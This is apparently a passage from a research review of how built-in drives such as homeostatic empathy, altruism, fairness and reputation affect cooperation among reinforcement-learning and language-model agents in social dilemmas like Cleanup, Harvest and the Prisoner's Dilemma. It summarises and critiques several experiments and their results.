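The squared drive makes an informed helper's generosity depend on both agents' needs. Suppose the partner is 0.4 below its set level. One item of food would reduce its drive by 0.07, which is worth 0.035 to the possessor. If the possessor is only 0.1 below its own level, eating the item would earn it 0.01, so it does better to give the food away. If it is 0.3 below, eating would earn 0.05, so it keeps the food. (This ignores the time spent walking.)

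Helping also took fairly little time in the row. Each agent needs an item of food about every 33 steps, and a round trip to feed the partner takes about 10. The possessor had time to feed both, so the experiment does not show how much it would sacrifice if there were not enough for both.

### Reading the partner's expression

In these experiments the simulator gave agents their partner's exact internal state, which no real agent could observe directly. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) replaced this state with an outward expression, a list of five numbers that a fixed random network produces from an agent's energy. The possessor observes both its own energy and its own expression, so it can train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applies this decoder to the partner's expression.

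This is a small version of Cannell's suggestion that agents base their models of others on themselves. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) used a related idea, in which an agent estimates another's reward by imagining the two have switched places. A separate selfishness setting controls how much that estimate counts.

The table shows how many steps the two agents survived on average in the row environment, over 20 runs:

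| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Sight of the partner's decoded energy | 342 | 295 |
| Decoded need in its drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Decoded need in its drive, sight of the expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Decoded need in its drive, sight of the decoded energy | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set level and never eats survives about 333 steps, so the possessors in the first two rows were probably giving it almost no food. They would still have given almost none even if they had learned to read the partner's state perfectly.

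In the last column, the decoder is untrained, so its estimate of the partner's need is meaningless. Yet the partner still lived several times longer than with a possessor that had no shared drive. The results varied widely between runs, and Yoshida and Man could not fully account for them. They did not see this effect in the food-sharing task.

The decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. It could badly misread a partner with a different body. The partner also can't choose its expression, so it can't exaggerate its hunger.

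### A smaller model with a costlier choice

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with an agent that plans by fixed rules and doesn't learn. In the simplest task, the possessor has one item of food and starts with energy 0.55, while its partner starts with 0.20. Eating the food leaves the possessor with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while passing it leaves the possessor with 0.54 and the partner with 0.44.

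The total is 0.98 either way, so passing moves energy from the better-off agent to the worse-off one. The possessor switches from eating to passing only when the weight on the partner's need reaches about 0.91. That weight is far above the 0.1 in the earlier calculation because the possessor now gives up food it could use.

In a longer task, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. It did so when its own regulation took the partner's need into account, but stopped when Sanyal cut that link or gave it a wrong reading of the partner's energy. These tests show which part of the program produced the helping. The tasks contain no randomness, so all 64 seeds gave identical results and the runs don't count as independent trials.

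Sanyal also varied the weight and the rate at which agents use energy. At a low rate, the possessor helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1, but at medium and high rates it didn't help at any of them. A shared need therefore doesn't guarantee help when agents use energy faster, which is when a partner is likely to need it most.

One term in the agent's evaluation of a plan is −0.4 times the combined distress of both agents, so the agent scores a plan higher if the plan leaves its partner less hungry. Sanyal still distinguishes the model from one with a reward for the partner's welfare, because the partner's need enters the agent's internal state before the agent evaluates its plans.

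### Whether selfish agents had a reason to help

These results support the coupling claim, that self-regarding drives need an other-regarding drive alongside them. They are weaker evidence against the emergence claim, because the selfish agents had so little to gain from helping.

In the food-sharing task, eating is the best action for the energy of the agent holding the food, whatever state its partner is in, so information about the partner could not have improved a selfish agent's choices. The result for cognitive empathy therefore follows from the rules of the task, and training mainly confirmed it. Sanyal makes the same point about the smaller model, where a weight of zero removes the only way the partner's state could affect the score.

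A possessor that always eats has no selfish reason to keep its partner alive, even though the partner's death ends the episode for both agents. Its drive stays constant, so it earns zero reward on every step and loses nothing when the episode ends. An agent with an empowerment drive might behave differently, since it would lose all its future options, but Yoshida and Man did not test one.

In the open field, either agent may later need rescuing, so this setting is closer to Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that agents will look after those they depend on. But while both can move, each has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, a benefit that far away is worth practically nothing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that plan for the long term or need each other often.

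*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separated predicting a partner from caring about its points in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As in the earlier example, two agents that cooperate get 3 points each, and if only one betrays the other, the betrayer gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If both betray, each gets 1. Pairs that learned to predict each other but gave no weight to each other's points cooperated in none of the 100 rounds. Pairs that gave a weight of 0.6 to the partner's points and 0.4 to their own cooperated in 95% of rounds.

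However, these agents looked only one round ahead, and defecting always earns more points in a single round. Suppose a selfish agent looks two rounds ahead and knows that its partner copies the agent's previous move. If the partner is about to cooperate, cooperating now and defecting next earns the agent 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the agent replans every round, it will keep cooperating. Consistent with this, Albarracin and colleagues found that agents with a weight of 0.3 cooperated with such a partner in 47% of rounds when they looked one round ahead and in 95% when they looked two ahead. Knowing what a partner will do can be enough for cooperation if the partner responds in kind.

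Concern for the partner also made agents easy to exploit. Against a partner that always defects, an agent that puts a weight of 0.6 on its partner's payoff values cooperating at 0.6 × 5 = 3 and defecting at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, so it cooperates every time, even though it predicts the defection almost perfectly. The homeostatic helper has some protection because it keeps its food when its own need is great enough and gains nothing by feeding a full partner.

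An agent shares because of its partner's need, and adding its own need for food probably helps by keeping it alive to go on sharing. Yoshida and Man did not train a possessor whose only drive was the partner's need, but such an agent would have no reason to eat. If it started with high energy, it could pass food at every step, but it would starve after about 20 steps on average, ending the episode. On the earlier test of how often agents help, the mix might therefore beat the partner's need alone only if help is counted over a whole lifetime.

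## Combining altruism, fairness and reputation

The empathic agents earned reward when their partner became less hungry. Most work on social dilemmas uses drives that depend on the points other agents earn, how evenly the points are divided, or how much each agent contributes to the group.

### Three terms and what they reward

Researchers usually add each of these terms to the agent's task reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) write altruism as a weight *a* on the average outcome of the other agents:

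F_altruism = a · x̄_others

An agent's outcome x is a running total of its rewards in which older rewards count for less. Agents rarely eat apples at the same step, so comparing rewards at single steps would make nearly every division look unequal.

A fairness term, usually called inequity aversion, penalises agent *i* for earning less than others and for earning more:

F_fairness = −α/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

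The weight α applies when the agent is behind and β when it is ahead. The reputation term used by Hughes and colleagues has a similar form but compares contributions instead of earnings:

F_reputation = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

In Cleanup, c is how much waste the agent has removed and c̄ is the group's average. α is between 2.4 and 3.0 and β is between 0.16 and 0.20, so an agent loses about 15 times as much by cleaning too little as by cleaning too much.

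The earlier example of four agents at a river shows how differently these terms work. Cleaning costs the cleaner 0.4 points overall and gives each of the other three 0.6. The table shows how much an agent's total reward changes if it cleans:

| Added term | Nobody else cleans | The other three clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Altruism, a = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fairness, α = 1 and β = 0.5 | −1.4 | 0.1 |
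| Reputation, α = 2.7 and β = 0.18 | −0.5 | 1.6 |

Only the altruistic agent would start cleaning by itself. The fairness and reputation terms can keep a group cleaning once it has begun, but they make starting harder, because the first cleaner falls behind in points and does more than its share of the work.

This is a reason to combine altruism with fairness, but the combination doesn't always help. With the weights in the table, an agent with both terms would gain 0.7 by joining three cleaners and lose 0.8 by cleaning alone. Compared with the altruist, it would be more willing to join a group that is already cleaning but less willing to start cleaning alone.

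The designer put other agents' earnings or contributions into these rewards, and the reputation term even specifies cleaning as the behavior that counts. The results are therefore not evidence about curiosity or empowerment, but they are a useful comparison because they show how much cooperation a drive can produce in a particular game.

### Altruism and fairness in one agent

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put both concerns into one formula. For two agents, each maximises

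u = ( α R_self^ρ + (1 − α) R_other^ρ )^(1/ρ)

R is the discounted total of an agent's future rewards, α sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it cares about equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, so the agent is altruistic but indifferent to inequality. As ρ falls towards zero, the formula approaches a weighted product, and as ρ becomes very negative, it approaches the lower of the two totals. The full version handles positive and negative totals separately.

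In Cleanup, they used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. The table shows how much an agent with α = 0.3 would value three ways of dividing ten points:

| Own points and partner's points | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 and 10 | 7.0 | 1.7 |

With ρ = 1, the agent most prefers to give everything away. Two agents with this preference can't both satisfy it, and one has to do most of the eating. Lowering ρ makes the equal division the best of the three.

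Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents ten times in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. They compared the combined agents with selfish agents, with agents rewarded for the pair's average points, and with inequity-averse agents:

| Agents | Points per step | Equality of points | Cleaning actions per step | Equality of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
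| Pair's average points | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The combined agents earned 72% more than the best agents with a single concern. But they cleaned only slightly more than agents rewarded for the pair's average, and the difference of 0.02 is smaller than the variation between runs. The main change was that both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs with the combined reward, and in none with the average reward.

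This comparison changes more than the fairness term, because averaging the pair's points is the same as setting α to 0.5 and ρ to 1. Wei and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, keeping α at 0.3 and lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2. The amount of cleaning didn't change significantly, but points and work were split more equally.

By the earlier test, which counts how often agents benefit others at a loss to themselves, the mix therefore did about as well as altruism alone, but it did better at getting both agents to do the work. The formula can't test fairness alone, because at α = 1 the partner's points disappear and ρ has no effect. The inequity-averse agents are the nearest substitute, but they compare past rewards, whereas the combined agents consider future ones.

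In Harvest, the combined agents earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for agents rewarded for the pair's average. Wei and colleagues appear to have used only one random seed for this comparison. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, so altruism probably accounts for most of the benefit in those groups.

The main Cleanup result also comes from pairs of agents, where the dilemma is milder than in larger groups. In every run, one of the two selfish agents cleaned, presumably because it received enough of the benefit itself.

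### Judging others by one's own rewards

All the agents in that experiment could see what their partner earned. Real agents would rarely have this information, so Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents need it. Each of their agents learns a model that predicts how many points it would get for a particular observation and action. It then applies the model to what other agents see and do. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple is worth a point can infer that another agent gained a point by eating an apple.

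This resembles the homeostatic agents that infer a partner's hunger with a decoder trained on themselves. Knowing another agent's reward doesn't give an agent a reason to care about it, so Mohamed and colleagues used the estimates in the altruism and fairness terms above. They tried two methods. One adds the term to the agent's reward, and the other leaves the reward unchanged but gives more credit to actions that turned out better for others than expected.

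They tested the method in three games, with eight training runs for each final setup. The simplest, Escape Room, has a door that opens only if at least half the agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 point for pulling it, and each agent at the open door gains 10. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. In groups of five, agents with estimated rewards reached the best possible total of 17 points, both with altruism and with one version of the fairness term.

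In Cleanup, altruistic agents that saw others' true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530 per episode. But the poorest of the five earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents with the fairness term and estimated rewards collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. As in the experiment with pairs, altruism was enough to get the river cleaned, and fairness affected who cleaned it.

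Surprisingly, the fairness term worked better with estimated rewards than with true ones. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. So agents that used true rewards and had a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating. The estimates also included what each agent would earn later, which largely corrected the distorted comparison.

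However, the prediction depended on seeing the whole map. When agents saw only their own surroundings, it was wrong about who was ahead, and cooperation among the fairness agents collapsed. The altruistic agents that changed how they credited actions still did well.

In Harvest, altruistic agents with estimated rewards collected twice as many apples as selfish ones, but altruistic agents with true rewards did even better. The reward model was least accurate in Harvest, partly because the beam's large penalties dominated what it learned.

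The method has two important limits. During training, agents still receive a lot of information, because they see everyone else's observations and actions, though not their rewards. They also judge others by their own preferences. In one test, two of five agents valued apples twice as much as the others, and the method couldn't detect this, although the groups still cooperated. Mohamed and colleagues tested altruism and fairness separately, so their study doesn't show what an agent with both drives would do.

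### Reputation in human and artificial groups

Hughes and colleagues compared agents with the reputation term to 120 people who played Cleanup in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and everyone could see how much the others had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same and their recent cleaning was hidden.

Both human and artificial groups cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. The agents compute their reputation reward from information about contributions, which the researchers corrupted in the anonymous condition. The reputation drive could hardly work without that information, so the agents' drop in cleaning is not very surprising. For the human players, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of recognising individuals from the effect of seeing their contributions.

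The way the groups organised the work is more informative, because the reward didn't specify it. People and agents both took turns cleaning, though they could have divided the river into territories, and groups that took turns more earned more. Hughes and colleagues think turn-taking is easier to learn. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarcer unless someone else goes to the river, so players can connect the scarcity with the cleaner's return. Five players moving at random would almost never stay in separate territories long enough to discover that dividing the river works.

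By the end of training, the reputation penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the reputation term mainly helps groups discover cleaning. But we would also expect small penalties from an effective deterrent. In the four-agent example, an agent incurs no reputation penalty while everyone cleans, yet it would stop cleaning if the penalty for stopping disappeared. Removing the term after training and letting the agents keep learning would show which explanation is right.

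"Reputation" is also a loose term here, because the agents' reward depended directly on how their contribution compared with the average, whether or not anyone treated good contributors better.

### Learning the drive instead of writing it

People wrote the formulas in these experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues used simulated evolution to find one. Their agents got an intrinsic reward from a very small neural network that took every player's recent rewards as input. The agents learned to act by ordinary reinforcement learning, while over a longer period the more successful reward networks were copied with small changes.

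The results depended on how they measured success and who played with whom:

| How reward networks evolved | Result |
|---|---|
| No reward network | About 0 points in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own, selected by its own points, in random groups | No improvement in Cleanup, a moderate one in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own, selected by its own points, with cooperators grouped together | Very high scores |
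| The whole group shares one, selected by the group's points | About as good as hand-written inequity aversion |

In a random group, an agent whose reward network motivates it to clean earns less than the agents that leave the cleaning to it. Selection by individual points therefore tends to remove such networks. When the whole group shares a network, no member can have a more selfish one, and networks that make groups better off spread. Grouping cooperators together protects them in a similar way, but it didn't help agents that had no reward network.

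This confirms the earlier concern about agents that learn their weights from their own task reward. Selection for individual success did little to preserve a concern for others that made an agent less successful. The successful version needed no hand-written altruism term, but a designer still had to select for the group's total, so it doesn't show that concern for others emerges from selfish training.

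Wang and colleagues also found that the two games favoured different reward networks, so no single mix of social drives is likely to be best everywhere. In Cleanup, finding others' rewards rewarding seemed to be enough. Harvest seemed to need a more complex combination, perhaps because agents also had to discourage each other from taking too many apples.

Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, learned a reward from examples instead. They recorded 500 episodes in which two agents moved at random around an apple tree, and removed some apples halfway through. They ranked the episodes by how well the group coped, using total consumption, remaining apples, inequality and how long agents went without food. They then fitted a reward that gave higher totals to the higher-ranked episodes.

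The best setup combined this collective reward with a reward for the agent's own apples. Agents trained with it ate the last apple in only 13.2% of test episodes, and ate more in total than agents rewarded only for their own apples. In some other setups, agents preserved the tree mainly by eating very little, so an agent may need a reward for its own apples alongside a collective one.

In a larger world with four agents, groups with the combined reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for groups with the ordinary reward. The method still relied on human judgement, because the researchers chose what counted as coping well and hand-designed the six features used in the best reward, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple.

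### Mixed drives and mixed populations

A group can also contain a mix of motives even when each agent has only one. For example, two altruists might clean the river while three selfish agents eat. An experiment on such a group can show whether agents with different motives work well together, but not whether altruism and selfishness work well in the same agent.

McKee and colleagues studied mixtures of this kind. They gave each agent a preferred ratio between others' average reward and its own, which they expressed as an angle:

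θ = arctan( average reward of others / own reward )

An agent with an angle of 45° prefers equal rewards. At 75° it prefers others to earn about 3.7 times as much as it does, and at 90° it prefers all the reward to go to others. The agent's total reward is

U = r − w · |θ_preferred − θ_actual|

where r is its task reward and w is a fixed weight. In some populations of 30, all agents had the same angle. In others, the angles varied around an average. Groups of five, drawn from the same population, then played together:

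| Population | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 45° | 1 | 0.54 | 666 | 0.97 |
| Varied around 45° | 6 | 0.38 | 764 | 0.95 |
| Varied around 75° | 1,939 | 0.87 | 1,168 | 0.76 |
| All at 90° | 564 | 0.41 | 1,553 | 0.29 |

In Cleanup, the population that varied around 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists and shared its points more equally. McKee and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to diversity, because uniform altruists tend to split into many helpers and a few eaters.

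But the experiments included no uniform population at 75°, so the average preference may explain much of the difference. An agent at 75° still aims for some reward for itself, while an agent at 90° ideally gets none. The table's comparison at 45° is fairer, and varying the angles there made little difference to the totals. Among the mixed populations, the amount of variation had no clear effect on median return in Cleanup, although it seemed to help slightly in HarvestPatch when agents were very altruistic on average.

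An experiment to separate the two kinds of mix would need to compare uniform and varied populations with the same average angle, and separately vary the terms inside each agent.

### Language models with several motives

Researchers can also give language-model agents motives, usually by describing them in the prompt. Unlike an agent given an intrinsic reward, a prompted agent doesn't learn by collecting reward, and it may already have learned from its training data how a generous or selfish person would act. Such an experiment can test whether the model acts on a described motive, but not whether that motive would lead a learning agent to discover cooperation.

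In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) gave five small language models the motive of staying active. Each model used energy for every word it generated, and larger models used more. A model could earn energy by answering questions, and could give energy to others. If it ran out, it stopped until another model donated some. Each model also had the goal of maximising its own energy in one condition, and the total energy of all five in the other.

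In the main experiment, no model donated when its goal was its own energy. With the group goal, one of the smallest models donated in 29% of its actions and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened with the selfish goal. It helped others to its own detriment only when a self-regarding motive was combined with an other-regarding one, as expected under the coupling claim.

However, the selfish models had little to gain by helping. Models that solved the same problem had to split the reward, so reviving another model could create a competitor. The experiment also had no group with only the collective goal, so it doesn't show whether the survival motive increased or reduced donations.

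Helping may even have made the group worse off. Most donations went to the two largest models, which earned less than half the energy they spent. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra energy charge for larger models, no model ran out of energy and none donated, even with the group goal. The models seem to have donated to rescue others rather than to share energy more equally.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested mixtures of motives more systematically in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They wrote 24 profiles that gave different priorities to a model's own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three social dilemmas, and the researchers used the models' choices to estimate how much weight the models actually gave each concern.

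These weights broadly matched the instructions, but they varied between models and games. Weights estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others, but those estimated from standard tests of social preferences, such as choosing how to divide money, did not do so consistently. A model whose choices show concern for others in a simple test may therefore act differently when that concern conflicts with its own payoff.

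The estimation method also allows for short-sighted planning, habits and random errors. Without this, a researcher could mistake poor planning for selfishness, or mistake an agent's expectation of being repaid for concern about its partner. The same problem arises with reinforcement learners, which may fail to clean a river because they haven't learned what cleaning does.

Other experiments suggest that prompts have limited control over motives. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that language models in repeated dilemmas often abandoned the moral choice when it lowered their payoffs. By contrast, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), which assigned models different levels of concern for others in a game about maintaining a shared system, suggests that models may have a prosocial default that a selfish prompt doesn't fully override. A cooperative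 result therefore needs to be compared with the result from the same model without the added motive.

Changing the rules can matter more than giving agents information about reputation. In *CoopEval* (2026), a reputation system raised the welfare of mixed groups of language models from 7% to 23% of the way to the best possible outcome, while binding contracts raised it to 80%. Both mechanisms change the agents' situation rather than their intrinsic drives, so a study that combines a motive with a reputation system would need to test each separately.

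*CuriousTogether* comes closer to the original question by telling language models to be curious. Groups whose members asked questions did better than groups without curiosity on seven of eight tasks, and in one test, stereotyped answers were 14.9 percentage points less common. But the tasks measured abilities such as reasoning and creativity, and none required an agent to give up anything for another.
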